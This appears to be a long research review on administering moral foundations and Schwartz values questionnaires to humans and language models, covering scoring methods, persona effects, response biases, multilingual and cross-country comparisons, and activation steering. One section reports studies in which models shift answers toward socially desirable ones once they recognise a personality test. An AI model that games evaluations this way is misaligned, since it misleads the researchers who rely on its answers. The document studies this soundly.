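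The claim that every foundation is moral is better supported, though authority is a doubtful case. All five foundations scored above the middle of the scale, but authority scored well below conformity and about the same as self-direction and limited government. Schein and Gray had suggested that some liberals endorse authority for practical reasons, because a workplace or an army needs someone in charge. Teas, Hanson and colleagues, who studied 3,327 people in *Values in Context*, also raise the possibility that authority reflects convention more than morality.

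People who endorsed the sanctity statements connected them with right and wrong more than people who endorsed the authority or loyalty statements connected those. Curry's theory of morality as cooperation would suggest a weaker result for sanctity, since it leaves sanctity out. The wording may have strengthened the connection, because one sanctity statement calls chastity a virtue and another is about calling unnatural acts wrong, so agreeing with either is already a moral judgment. A conformity statement about avoiding anything that people would say is wrong may have had a similar effect on the result for conformity.

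The ratings also come only from people who agreed with a statement. Those who rejected the statements generally gave lower moral ratings, especially for the foundations and Schwartz's values. The sanctity figure therefore shows that people who care about purity tend to see it as moral, not that most Americans do.

The order of the values was fairly similar in other samples. Rankings from two earlier online samples correlated .86 with each other, and care came top in both, although the gap between the top and bottom values was more than twice as large in one sample. Liberals' and conservatives' ratings correlated .77. Religion may matter more than politics. *Religiosity and the value of being moral* found, in studies of Jews in Israel and mainly Christian Americans, that the values people connect with being moral depend on how religious they are.

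Jung and Clifford also tested whether calling a value moral makes a practical difference. The same respondents read descriptions of six imaginary people, each of whom agreed or disagreed with a statement the respondent had rated. They then said how comfortable they would be having each person look after their house. On a scale from 0 to 1, disagreement lowered trust by .03 when the respondent saw the statement as unconnected to right and wrong, and by .13 when they saw a very strong connection. The four most divisive values overall were benevolence and universalism from Schwartz's framework and care and fairness from Moral Foundations Theory, so for these concerns, at least, the choice of framework made little difference.

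### What is wrong and what matters to me

Even where the content matches, moral foundations questionnaires measure what people consider wrong, while Schwartz surveys measure what matters in their own lives, so an honest person can give answers that seem to conflict.

An imaginary respondent called Farah keeps her religion's fasts and celebrates its festivals as her grandparents did. She rates a portrait of someone who follows family customs 6, meaning very much like her, so her tradition score is high. But she answers 0 when the MFQ asks whether conforming to the traditions of society matters to right and wrong, because she thinks other people do nothing wrong by ignoring such customs.

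Her answers about kindness differ in the other direction. She rates cruelty as extremely relevant to right and wrong but gives only a 4 to the portrait of someone who helps the people around them. She spends most of her time on religious study and doesn't see many people. Her two answers are consistent because avoiding cruelty takes none of her time, while helping others would leave her less time to study.

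The contrast is sharpest between the Schwartz questionnaires and the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which are about other people's acts. It is weaker with the MFQ-2, because its respondents rate how well statements describe them, much as PVQ respondents do.

Jung and Clifford kept the content constant by asking people both whether they agreed with a statement and whether their answer was a moral one. To do so, they reworded the MFQ's relevance items as personal aims, such as never being cruel, so their care rating is partly about people's standards for themselves. A direct test of how these standards differ from judgments of others would use a single act, such as leaving a family business for a competitor. The same people would rate how important it is to them not to do it and how wrong it would be for somebody else to do it. Since the act would be the same, any gap between the answers would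 come from the question.

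## How a questionnaire is given to a language model

To test a language model, researchers turn each questionnaire item into a prompt, extract a number from each response and combine the numbers into scores. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) gave the MFQ to 15 models this way in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*. They published their prompts, so we can follow one item through the process.

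### From prompt to score

For the item on whether someone suffered emotionally, a researcher asks the model how relevant this consideration is to its thinking about right and wrong. The prompt includes the six ratings with their meanings and an instruction to answer with an integer from 0 to 5, followed by the reasoning. A program then extracts the integer. The explanation can't have influenced the rating, because the model writes the rating first.

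Costa and colleagues sent each item in a separate request so that earlier items could not affect the answer. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* put all 57 PVQ-RR portraits into one prompt because it examined whether the answers within a session fit together as one person's would. It also presented the portraits one after another to two Llama models and compared the resulting maps of values with the human map. Neither format was consistently more humanlike. Presenting the portraits one after another brought the larger model's map closer to the human one when the model answered as invented characters (the distance fell from .40 to .20), but moved it further away when the model answered as people with given names (the distance rose from .44 to .69).

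Some responses contain no usable number. Costa and colleagues repeated these requests and, if necessary, accepted a rating that came later in the response. If a model still left any question unrated under a persona, they dropped that persona from the model's results. The models were therefore not all scored on the same personas, and the missing ones were those that provoked refusals.

Changing the instructions can reduce refusals. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models a large set of questionnaires. With neutral instructions, 7.1% of responses were unusable, but when the prompt asked for a typical human's answer, only 3.1% were. Those answers describe other people, however, as do the answers to Luther and Brown's reworded questions.

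Costa and colleagues asked each question ten times and averaged the ratings before scoring the foundations in the usual way. Abdulhai and colleagues asked each question 50 times and used the most common answer, because no person could give a fractional rating. Using only the most common answer loses information. If a model answers 3 in 26 runs and 4 in the other 24, its score is 3, the same as if it had answered 3 every time.

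The last step is to compare the model's scores with a human baseline. Abdulhai and colleagues added up the absolute differences between the model's five foundation scores and a human group's averages. This gives one number per group, but it doesn't show whether the model scored above or below the group on a given foundation. For the PVQ-RR, *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* centred the scores and compared their order with the human ranking from Schwartz and Cieciuch's study. This comparison ignores the size of the gaps between values.

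### Sampled answers and option probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can have it answer a question many times and count the answers, or read the probabilities of the answer digits directly if the provider reveals them.

Suppose a model gives the rating 2 a probability of 0.1, the rating 3 a probability of 0.6 and the rating 4 a probability of 0.3. The expected score is

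0.1 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 = 3.2

Reporting only the most common answer, 3, omits that the model is three times as likely to answer 4 as 2. The standard deviation of the answers is 0.6, so an average of ten sampled answers has a standard error of 0.6/√10 = 0.19. One researcher could easily get an average of 3.0 and another 3.4 from the same model. Calculating the mean from the model's probabilities gives 3.2 with a single request.

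Both methods depend on the temperature setting. If the probabilities above are for a temperature of 1, then at temperature T each one becomes proportional to

p^(1/T)

At a temperature of 0.1, which Costa and colleagues used, the rating 3 would have a probability of 99.9%. Ten samples would almost certainly all be 3s, and the expected score would fall to 3.0. Sampling at a low temperature and reading the probabilities at a temperature of 1 can therefore give different scores for the same model. When Costa and colleagues compared the methods at matching temperatures on small OpenAI models, the results agreed well.

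Reading the first token's probabilities works only if the response starts with the rating. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the method suited earlier models, which followed instructions too poorly for researchers to interpret their text. A chat model may start with a phrase such as "My answer is", so the first token may reveal little about its choice. *My Answer is C* (2024) tested this on multiple-choice exam questions. For a small Llama 2 chat model, the most probable option at the first token differed from the written answer 51.4% of the time. The model's accuracy was 41.0% when the researchers read the text and 34.9% when they used the first token.

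Larger models generally had fewer mismatches, and the instruction to start with an integer should also reduce them. But Costa and colleagues' formula rescales the probabilities of the six digits to add up to 1. If the digits together had only a 5% probability before rescaling, the score would be based on answers the model rarely gives. Researchers who use this method should report the digits' total probability before rescaling.

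### One respondent or many?

Researchers disagree about what counts as the respondent. If a model counts as one respondent, the variation among its repeated answers is noise, and more repeats only make the average more precise. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) took roughly this approach, running each test 100 times and reporting the mean and variance. Psychologists measure the stability of people's scores by correlating two rounds of testing, which shows whether the people who scored highest the first time also score highest the second time. Researchers can't calculate this correlation for a single model, because it requires scores from several respondents.

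Researchers who treat a model as a population have to choose its members. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* created them with persona prompts. Some prompts combined a random age, gender, job and hobby. Others used a title and surname, with 60 names from each of five ethnic groups, or a short description that the model wrote. Another method, value anchoring, tells the model to answer as someone who holds a particular value. An average over any of these groups depends on the mix of personas, and equal numbers from five ethnic groups are not a sample of any particular country.

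The choice can completely change Cronbach's alpha. Suppose that a model's repeated answers to the six care items vary independently, each with a variance of 0.36. The variance of the total is then 6 × 0.36 = 2.16, the same as the sum of the item variances, so

α = 6/5 × (1 − 2.16/2.16) = 0

Now suppose that the researcher adds personas, which raise or lower all six answers together with a variance of 1. The item variances add up to 6 × 1.36 = 8.16, and the variance of the total is 36 + 2.16 = 38.16, so

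α = 6/5 × (1 − 8.16/38.16) = .94

The model and the noise are the same in both cases. The first result doesn't mean the model is unreliable, because its average may be very stable. The second shows that the personas differ from one another in a consistent way. If every run gives identical answers, alpha is undefined, because the formula divides by zero. *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?* reports a similar problem. One model's scores on some values never varied at temperature 0, so correlations between the values couldn't be calculated.

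Factor analysis has the same problem. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that factor analysis needs correlations from a sample of respondents and assumes that the items relate to the factors in the same way for all of them. Treating each model as one respondent provides such a sample, but that assumption may not hold across models, and versions of the same model are hardly independent.

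*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) ran its questionnaire 30 times on each of 25 models. It used the first 15 runs to find five factors and the other 15 to confirm them. Since both halves use the same models, a successful confirmation would show that the pattern recurs when those models retake the questionnaire, but not that 25 other models would produce the same five factors.

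### How far personas move MFQ scores

Costa and colleagues built a benchmark that separates noise from the effect of personas. They asked each model all 30 MFQ questions ten times for each of 100 persona descriptions, which took 30,000 requests per model.

Their measure of robustness is how little the answers vary when the model gets the same persona and question again:

R = 1 / (average standard deviation of repeated answers)

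Susceptibility is how much the answers vary between personas. For each question, the researchers take the standard deviation of the personas' average ratings, then average over the questions:

S = average over questions of (standard deviation across personas)

If three personas averaged 2, 3 and 4 on a question, that question would contribute 0.82 to S. The table shows the range within each family of models. Its third column is 1/R, which converts robustness back into points on the rating scale.

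| Family | Robustness (R) | Typical variation between repeats, in points | Susceptibility (S), in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 92–108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini | 10–28 | 0.04–0.10 | 0.81–1.04 |
| GPT | 10–14 | 0.07–0.10 | 0.66–0.83 |
| Llama | 4.4–4.6 | 0.22–0.23 | 0.67–0.71 |
| DeepSeek | 3.3–4.1 | 0.24–0.31 | 0.70–0.79 |
| Grok | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77–0.92 |

The most robust model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, has an R about 33 times that of the least robust. Its scores vary by 0.01 points, compared with 0.31 for the least robust model. Even a variation of 0.31 points is much smaller than the effect of changing the persona. For example, one persona raised the models' average authority score from 2.55 to 4.58, while another lowered it to 1.64.

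A model with a high R gives almost the same rating each time it gets the same prompt at a low temperature. A high R doesn't show that the model resists personas, since R and S are practically uncorrelated (−.03) across the 15 models. High susceptibility isn't necessarily a fault, because the model is prompted to play a character, and characters with different morals should give different answers.

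Model family accounted for 96% of the variation in robustness (on a logarithmic scale), and larger models were not systematically more robust. Costa and colleagues infer that robustness comes mainly from the training that follows pretraining. Because susceptibility varied little and had no clear link to family, they attribute it mainly to pretraining. The evidence for this second claim is weaker, since family still accounted for 54% of the variation in susceptibility, and with only 15 models a real family effect could easily fail to reach significance. Companies also differ in their pretraining data, so comparing families can't separate the effects of the two stages.

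### Bias towards one end of the scale

A model may also favour high or low numbers whatever the item is about. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, looked for this in 56 models, using tests of personality and attitudes to risk. Many of these tests include reversed items. For instance, agreeing with "I worry about things" raises a neuroticism score, while agreeing with "I keep my cool" lowers it.

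On a scale from 1 to 5, with a midpoint of 3, the researchers estimated

trait = 3 + (average on normal items − average on reversed items) / 2

bias = (average on normal items + average on reversed items) / 2 − 3

A model that averages 4 on both the items describing anxiety and those describing calm gets a trait score of 3, meaning it seems neither anxious nor calm, and a bias of +1, meaning it seems inclined to pick high numbers. On the personality test, bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between models and 9–16% of the differences between people. Five models gave the same number for every item.

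This bias can make a test look reliable. On tests with few or no reversed items, the models' alphas were between .85 and .96. On tests with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items, answers to different items were almost unrelated, and some alphas were negative. The pattern held whether the researchers took the models' answers from their text or from probabilities, and when they reversed the whole scale. The bias was about half as large in proprietary models as in open ones, but still more than twice as large as in the average person.

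Meyer and colleagues did not test the MFQ or the PVQ. But neither questionnaire has reversed items, so a high alpha across models is weak evidence that the models differ in their morals or values. A constant bias would distort a model's raw MFQ scores, but not the gap between individualizing and binding scores or a centred PVQ profile.

### Recognising a test and answering to look good

People often give answers that make them look good, and language models can do the same. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) gave several models a 100-item personality test and varied the number of items in each prompt. When GPT-4 received 20 items at once instead of one, its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41 on a five-point scale, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. Its scores on all five traits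 moved in the socially desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

This is probably because more items make the test easier to recognise. When given five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. When GPT-4 was given a single item, telling it that it was taking a personality test had about the same effect as showing it five items. Asking one item at a time therefore helps only if the instructions don't reveal the test. Plisiecki and colleagues announce a psychometric questionnaire at the start of their neutral prompt, whereas Costa and colleagues just ask the question in their template.

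The models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, tested nine newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered a personality test as 50 invented people, once honestly and once trying to make a good impression. With ordinary ratings, scores shifted significantly in the desirable direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. When the models instead had to compare two equally desirable statements, scores did so for only 4 of the 45, but they matched the invented people's assigned traits less closely. Because the models were told to make a good impression, the experiment doesn't show how much they do so without being asked.

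The bias that Meyer and colleagues measured is a separate problem, because it does not depend on an item's content. A model that always picks the admirable answer rates normal and reversed items in opposite directions, so its answers would count as a real trait under their method.

Both experiments on looking good used personality tests, but the MFQ and PVQ seem open to the same bias. On the MFQ, agreeing that compassion is the most crucial virtue obviously looks good, but which answer about chastity looks good depends on the audience. The bias could therefore raise care scores more than sanctity scores. The closest evidence concerns political attitudes. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025), GPT-4.1-mini simulated respondents to a 2020 American election survey. On questions about drug addiction and racial diversity, nearly all the simulated respondents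 chose the same option, while real respondents were spread across several.

A model can look good on a portrait questionnaire by rating itself as very like the caring person and not at all like the one who wants to be rich. Centring doesn't correct this. If these ratings raise the model's benevolence score by half a point and lower its power score by half a point, its average stays about the same, but the gap between the two scores grows by a full point.

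Portraits also require the model to compare itself with a person. Plisiecki and colleagues found that a single dimension accounted for 47.1% of the variation between models' scores on 45 questionnaires. This dimension partly reflected how readily a model endorsed statements about feelings and bodily experiences, and partly how socially desirable the statements were. A model that avoids claiming a human life might give a low rating to a portrait of someone who enjoys life's pleasures, which would lower its hedonism score for a reason unrelated to its priorities. MFQ items about other people's cruelty or unfairness should be less affected, but the MFQ statement about pride in one's country has the same problem.

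### Wording, language and remembered items

Small details of a prompt can affect a model's ratings. Abdulhai and colleagues included the sentence "The sky is blue" in their prompt as an example, and changed its relevance label from run to run. The temperature was 0, so most of the variation in the answers probably came from that label. In one version of GPT-3, the label made no difference to the rating for emotional suffering, but the ratings for showing love of one's country had a standard deviation of 1.44 points on a six-point scale. Rewording the items may matter less, since Salecha and colleagues found about the same shift towards admirable answers when they paraphrased the personality items.

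Language is another possible source of error. In Luther and Brown's study, switching Hofstede's questions from English to Chinese moved the models' scores closer to China's. The language itself could cause such a shift, but so could a translation that changed an item's meaning. This problem can affect both agreement statements and portraits.

The tests may also be in the models' training data. Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, checked 21 models for this with English items only. They asked the models to recite items, fill in a missing keyword and choose the answer that would produce a given score.

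| Task | MFQ | PVQ-40 | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the recited item to the real one | .17 | .37 | .30 (MFQ) and .41 (PVQ-40) for a plain definition of the foundation or value |
| Missing keywords recovered | 35% | 57% | 25% (MFQ) and 41% (PVQ-40) for models near the bottom of the ranking |
| Average error in reaching a target score, in points | 0.68 | 0.35 | 2.17 for random answers |

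Han and colleagues conclude that the PVQ-40 is more contaminated than the MFQ, which fits the PVQ-40's wider use in research. But the items the models produced were, on average, less similar to the real ones than a plain definition was, so most models were not reciting the tests word for word. The PVQ-40's keywords may also be easier to guess, since even low-scoring models recovered 41% of them. GPT-5 showed the strongest sign of memorization, recovering 79% of the keywords across four questionnaires.

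Reaching a target score required little memory, because the prompt included the item, the value it measures and the possible answers. A model only had to understand that when a portrait describes someone who seeks power, answering "very much like me" gives a high score for power. Knowing this makes it easier to produce a chosen profile, but the experiment did not test whether models do so without being given a target.

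## What moral foundations tests show about language models

The first studies found that language models answered like conservatives. Abdulhai and colleagues compared PaLM and four versions of GPT-3 with liberals, moderates and conservatives in samples of American students, Korean students and anonymous internet users. Summed across all five foundations, the answers of one GPT-3 version, DaVinci2, differed by 1.23 points from those of conservative internet users and by 4.03 points from those of liberal ones. PaLM was closest to conservative Koreans, at 0.90, but moderate Koreans were at 0.93, and that difference is too small to support any conclusion about PaLM's politics.

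DaVinci2 weighted the foundations fairly evenly, which may reflect a tendency to pick similar numbers more than any political leaning. The same doubt applies to the finding in *AI Psychometrics* that models stressed authority, loyalty and purity more than moderate Americans did. When Abdulhai and colleagues told DaVinci2 that it was politically conservative, its answers became less like those of real conservatives, because it gave too little weight to fairness. They suspect that the model learned a caricature of conservatism from its training data.

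*Investigating Political and Demographic Associations in Large Language Models* (Smith-Vaniz, Lyon and colleagues, 2025) describes other early work, in which Simmons asked models for arguments instead of ratings. Simmons gave the models short moral scenarios along with a political identity, and they had to say whether an action was justifiable and argue for their answer. A liberal or conservative identity led them to use more of the foundations associated with that side. The models could therefore argue from either side's morality when given a political identity, but this left open how they would respond without one.

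### Models and Americans on the same vignettes

Kirgis had a direct human comparison, because a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated the Moral Foundations Vignettes for Clifford and colleagues. The 21 models came from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Each model rated each vignette in a separate request, on the usual scale from 0 to 4. For each company and foundation, Kirgis then calculated

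gap = average over vignettes of (model's rating − average American rating)

On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of the three binding foundations less harshly, most of all loyalty. One loyalty vignette describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. The models still ranked the foundations by severity in roughly the same order as people did.

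The vignettes also include breaches of custom that hardly anyone would call immoral, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone. Models from Meta and xAI rated these at least as harshly as Americans did, while the other models' average ratings were near zero. Most of the models were therefore not just picking high numbers, which makes their harsh ratings for cruelty and cheating more informative.

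Kirgis scored most of the OpenAI models and both xAI models from the probabilities of their three most likely answers, and the rest from ten sampled answers. The formula for the first method doesn't rescale the three probabilities to add up to 1, so a score comes out slightly too low when their total is less than 1. This probably doesn't explain why OpenAI's models rated disloyalty so mildly, since xAI's models were scored with the same formula and stayed closer to the American averages.

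Kirgis used principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of scores that vary most, to see how the models differed. The largest difference was mainly in loyalty. The second largest was between models that gave more weight to sanctity and models that gave more weight to fairness and liberty.

At almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American averages than the smaller ones. They gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. But a company's more capable models are usually newer and trained differently, so capability may not be the cause. All the models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and the trend may have changed since.

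Kirgis also measured the moral vocabulary in the comments that models could add after each rating. Models from xAI used the language of care and fairness less than those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which is broadly consistent with their ratings. Since the models commented after rating, the comments may only be rationalisations of the ratings.

### Which foundations go together

If models' scores reflect the foundations that the theory describes, a model that is unusually strict about loyalty should also be strict about authority. Kirgis tested this with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models on two foundations. Without ties, it is

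ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A correlation of 1 means that the two orders are identical.

| Foundations | What the theory predicts | What Kirgis found |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, authority and sanctity with one another | Strong correlations | The strongest correlations of all |
| Loyalty with fairness, sanctity with liberty | Weak correlations | Weak correlations |
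| Care with fairness | A strong correlation | No strong correlation |
| Care with sanctity, care with authority | Weak correlations | Strong correlations |

The binding foundations went together, but the individualizing ones, care and fairness, did not. Kirgis suggests that care goes with sanctity and authority because every company tries to reduce toxic output, whatever other values its models have. If some models tend to judge everything harshly, that could also link care with sanctity, but it should have linked care with fairness too.

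These correlations come from only 21 models. If the models were independent, a correlation would have to exceed about .43 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The real threshold is higher because models from the same company clustered together.

Oliver, Crawley and colleagues, in *Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, gave 90 of the vignettes to six models, five times each. All six rated violations of care and fairness as worse than violations of the binding foundations, by 0.53 points (Grok 3) to 0.93 points (Claude). Averaged over the models, fairness violations scored 2.86 and loyalty violations 1.50. The study has no human ratings, so this gap doesn't show that models care less about loyalty than people do. The loyalty vignettes may describe milder acts, as Kirgis's finding about the shared order suggests.

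The repeated runs are more useful, because they show how stable the ratings were. Oliver and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

ICC = variance between vignettes / (variance between vignettes + variance between repeats)

The intraclass correlation (ICC) between repeated ratings ranged from .51 for Gemini 2.0 Flash to .77 for GPT-4 over all the vignettes. It was between .60 and .90 for sanctity, but between .05 and .57 for loyalty. The loyalty figures may exaggerate the instability, because the ICC also falls when ratings differ less between vignettes. If the variance between repeats is 0.2, the ICC is .83 when the variance between vignettes is 1, but .50 when it is 0.2. Loyalty vignettes that all get ratings of 1 or 2 would therefore produce a low ICC. An average over many of them can still be reliable, but a claim about a single loyalty vignette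 needs more repeats.

### Agreement with everything

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues used moral statements such as "If I saw a mother slapping her child, I would be outraged" instead of vignettes. The statements came from the 2009 study by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, which also provided answers from 1,174 liberals and 500 conservatives for comparison. They tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek's chat model and an open version of Vicuna without the usual safety training.

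The models agreed more strongly than both liberals and conservatives with the statements for every foundation. The first two columns of figures show the differences in points on a six-point scale. The last two show these differences minus their column's average (0.88 for liberals and 0.70 for conservatives), which removes a constant tendency to agree.

| Foundation | Models minus liberals | Models minus conservatives | Minus liberals, adjusted | Minus conservatives, adjusted |
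|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | +0.18 | +0.73 | −0.71 | +0.03 |
| Fairness | +0.29 | +0.97 | −0.59 | +0.27 |
| Loyalty | +0.95 | +0.66 | +0.07 | −0.03 |
| Authority | +1.30 | +0.48 | +0.41 | −0.22 |
| Sanctity | +1.70 | +0.65 | +0.81 | −0.04 |

Smith-Vaniz and colleagues concluded that the models matched neither group and had no consistent political direction. This is true of the raw scores, but after the adjustment, the models' profile has nearly the same shape as the conservatives' and a very different shape from the liberals'. The researchers also found that the models' default answers resembled those they gave when told to answer as conservatives, with only the fairness scores differing significantly.

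A tendency to agree with every statement could produce this resemblance without any conservative leaning. On a six-point scale, someone who already agrees strongly with the care statements can't score much higher on them, but can score much higher on the sanctity statements. The tendency therefore flattens the profile, and subtracting a constant from every score doesn't restore its shape. Smith-Vaniz and colleagues say further experiments are needed to determine whether the high scores come from this tendency or from their prompt.

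The study also helps explain why Abdulhai and colleagues and Kirgis reached opposite conclusions. Kirgis also tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, and the other models in this study, apart from Vicuna, are closely related to ones he tested. Models of about the same age can evidently look liberal when they judge vignettes and closer to conservative when they respond to statements. The difference in tests therefore explains the opposite conclusions better than a general move to the left between 2023 and 2025. This explanation also fits the inconsistency that Nunes and colleagues found between models' MFQ and vignette scores.

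The models' scores were within 0.29 points of real liberals' on every foundation when they answered as liberals, but were off by 0.44 to 0.80 points when they answered as conservatives. Adding a biography made the conservative answers much less accurate. The researchers used survey data on liberals and conservatives to write 14 biographies for each group, including one of a 61-year-old who owns a hardware shop in a small town in Iowa. With the conservative biographies, the models' authority scores differed from real conservatives' by 1.38 points, or 2.64 standard deviations. Nobody in the comparison data had answered as one of these characters, so some of the error may come from biographies that are more extreme than the typical conservative.

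### The revised questionnaire in eight languages

Aksoy (2024), in *Whose Morality Do They Speak?*, gave the MFQ-2 to four models 100 times in each of eight languages. In the table, the first score is the average for English, French, Spanish and Russian, and the second for Arabic, Farsi, Japanese and Chinese. The scale runs from 1 to 5.

| Model | Care | Proportionality | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
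| GPT-4o mini | 4.64 / 4.27 | 4.00 / 3.96 | 2.59 / 3.08 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 4.70 / 4.07 | 4.23 / 3.30 | 2.66 / 2.74 |
| Mistral NeMo | 3.97 / 3.13 | 3.43 / 2.83 | 2.66 / 2.40 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 4.04 / 3.59 | 3.54 / 3.08 | 2.42 / 2.19 |

Every model scored highest on care and lowest on equality among the six foundations, in both groups of languages. The equality scores could be low partly because it is hard for any respondent to agree with a statement such as that everyone should earn the same.

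The four models gave higher care, loyalty and purity scores in the first group of languages than in the second. Aksoy suggests that this could reflect cultural differences or a shortage of training data in the other languages. Most differences between English and other languages were small, with Spanish the main exception, so the results aren't evidence that models simply apply English moral norms everywhere.

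Aksoy then compared the models with 100 people in each of six languages, using answers that Atari and colleagues had collected. GPT-4o mini did not differ significantly from people on loyalty or authority, and GPT-3.5 did not differ significantly on loyalty or proportionality. Llama differed from people on every foundation except care, and Mistral differed on all of them. The GPT models therefore did not show the large loyalty gap that Kirgis found.

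Pooling the languages could have hidden such a gap, because a score that is too high in one language can cancel out a score that is too low in another. The deviations were larger in Arabic and Japanese than in English. Another problem is that the prompt forbade any negative sentence about the subject, but the lowest answer on the scale is "Does not describe me at all." A model that took the rule literally would avoid that answer, which could raise its scores on every foundation.

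### Estimating the morals of 48 countries

Moral foundations tests can also measure how accurately models estimate what other people value. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) compared models' estimates for 48 countries with survey answers from 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would answer questions about the six MFQ-2 foundations. They asked each question ten times, collected 103,680 answers, and weighted the human data to match each country's age and sex distribution.

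For each country, they measured the overall error as a distance:

distance = √(sum over the six foundations of (estimate − survey average)²)

If the estimates are off by half a point on every foundation, the distance is √(6 × 0.25) = 1.22 whether they are too high or too low, so the researchers also looked at the direction of the errors.

The models overestimated moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in non-Western countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Dolan reports that they tended to overestimate care and authority in the West and to underestimate equality and purity in most countries. The errors were largest for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. An earlier version of the study, *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, also found that models overestimated care and underestimated purity most clearly.

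To check whether the English questions had caused the errors, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries in local languages and put the questions to the models in the same languages. The models still underestimated moral concern outside the West. The pattern also appeared when they used Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, with data from 63 countries, so it doesn't depend on the choice of foundations.

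Some of the error may come from national differences in how people use rating scales. Centring both the human and the estimated scores would show how much of the error concerns moral priorities rather than scale use. The human samples may also overrepresent educated people with international connections, because they came from online surveys.

According to UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026), Zewail thinks the work gives insight into the models' own value structure. The study's design doesn't support that conclusion. If a British historian misjudges what Moroccans think of purity, that is a factual mistake, and we learn nothing from it about the historian's own view of purity. The result is strong evidence against using these models as substitutes for survey respondents, which is the study's practical conclusion.

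### How foundations appear inside a model

Questionnaire answers can't show whether a model has anything like a concept of loyalty or only reproduces familiar phrases about it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* looked for such concepts inside 14 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Seven were base models, and the other seven were their instruction-tuned versions.

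A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it represents the text so far as an activation, a list of thousands of numbers. The researchers took about 200 scenarios for each foundation, most of which GPT-5 mini had written and people had checked. They ran the scenarios through each model and recorded the activation at the end of each one. For loyalty, for example, they then calculated

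v = average activation for loyalty scenarios − average activation for other scenarios

The result is a direction along which the model's activations for loyalty differ from the rest. To check that this direction didn't just reflect the style of the scenarios, the researchers used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. They measured how far each post's activation lay along the direction and compared the labelled posts' scores with those of a comparison group.

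The expected difference appeared in all 35 combinations of base model and foundation, ranging from 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations, with a median of 0.39 for authority and 0.24 for loyalty. These differences are modest, although the study calls the foundations highly separable. If both groups of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a difference of 0.24 means that a random loyalty post scores higher than a random comparison post about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the largest difference, for sanctity in a small Qwen model, raises this only to 69%.

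The researchers also broke the directions into smaller parts with sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of features:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a fixed direction, each f shows how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Only a few features are active at a time, which makes each one more likely to represent something specific. The team selected the ten features closest to each foundation's direction and examined the web pages that activated them most. In one Llama model, the care features included separate ones for physical suffering and emotional distress.

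So far, this shows only that the directions go along with moral content. The last step, called steering, tests whether they influence answers. While the model processes a question, the researchers add a multiple of the direction to its activation:

new activation = activation + αv

A positive α should raise the foundation's score, and a negative α should lower it. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, MFQ-2 scores changed almost linearly with α. Adding only the ten selected features had at least as strong an effect in 17 of the 20 cases tested. Moderate steering left the models' general abilities intact, so damage to the models doesn't explain the changes in score. Steering also shifted answers on a Schwartz questionnaire and a question about political ideology in the directions that research on people suggests.

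This makes it less plausible that the questionnaire answers come purely from phrase-matching, but it does not show how much weight a model gives each foundation.

The base model in every pair distinguished the foundations, which is some evidence that the ability comes from pretraining. Later training changed this ability differently in each family, with no common shift towards care and fairness. It increased the separation of care by 0.35 in the smaller Llama model and of sanctity by 0.25 in Mistral, but reduced the separation of all five foundations in the smallest Qwen model.

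The study also presents its separate directions as evidence for several moral foundations and against Kurt Gray's view that all moral judgment is about harm. This is its weakest argument, because the method only requires that two sets of texts differ, so it could probably find separate directions for cooking and football too. Gray's claim is about why people condemn both betrayal and sexual misconduct, and it is compatible with a separate direction for each topic.

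### Are language models liberal?

The best evidence for a liberal slant is Kirgis's comparison with Americans. Oliver and colleagues also asked each model, after each round of ratings, to summarise its political ideology based on its own justifications, and in 21 of 30 cases the answer was progressive. That is evidence of how models label themselves, but a model could have learned the label separately from the ratings.

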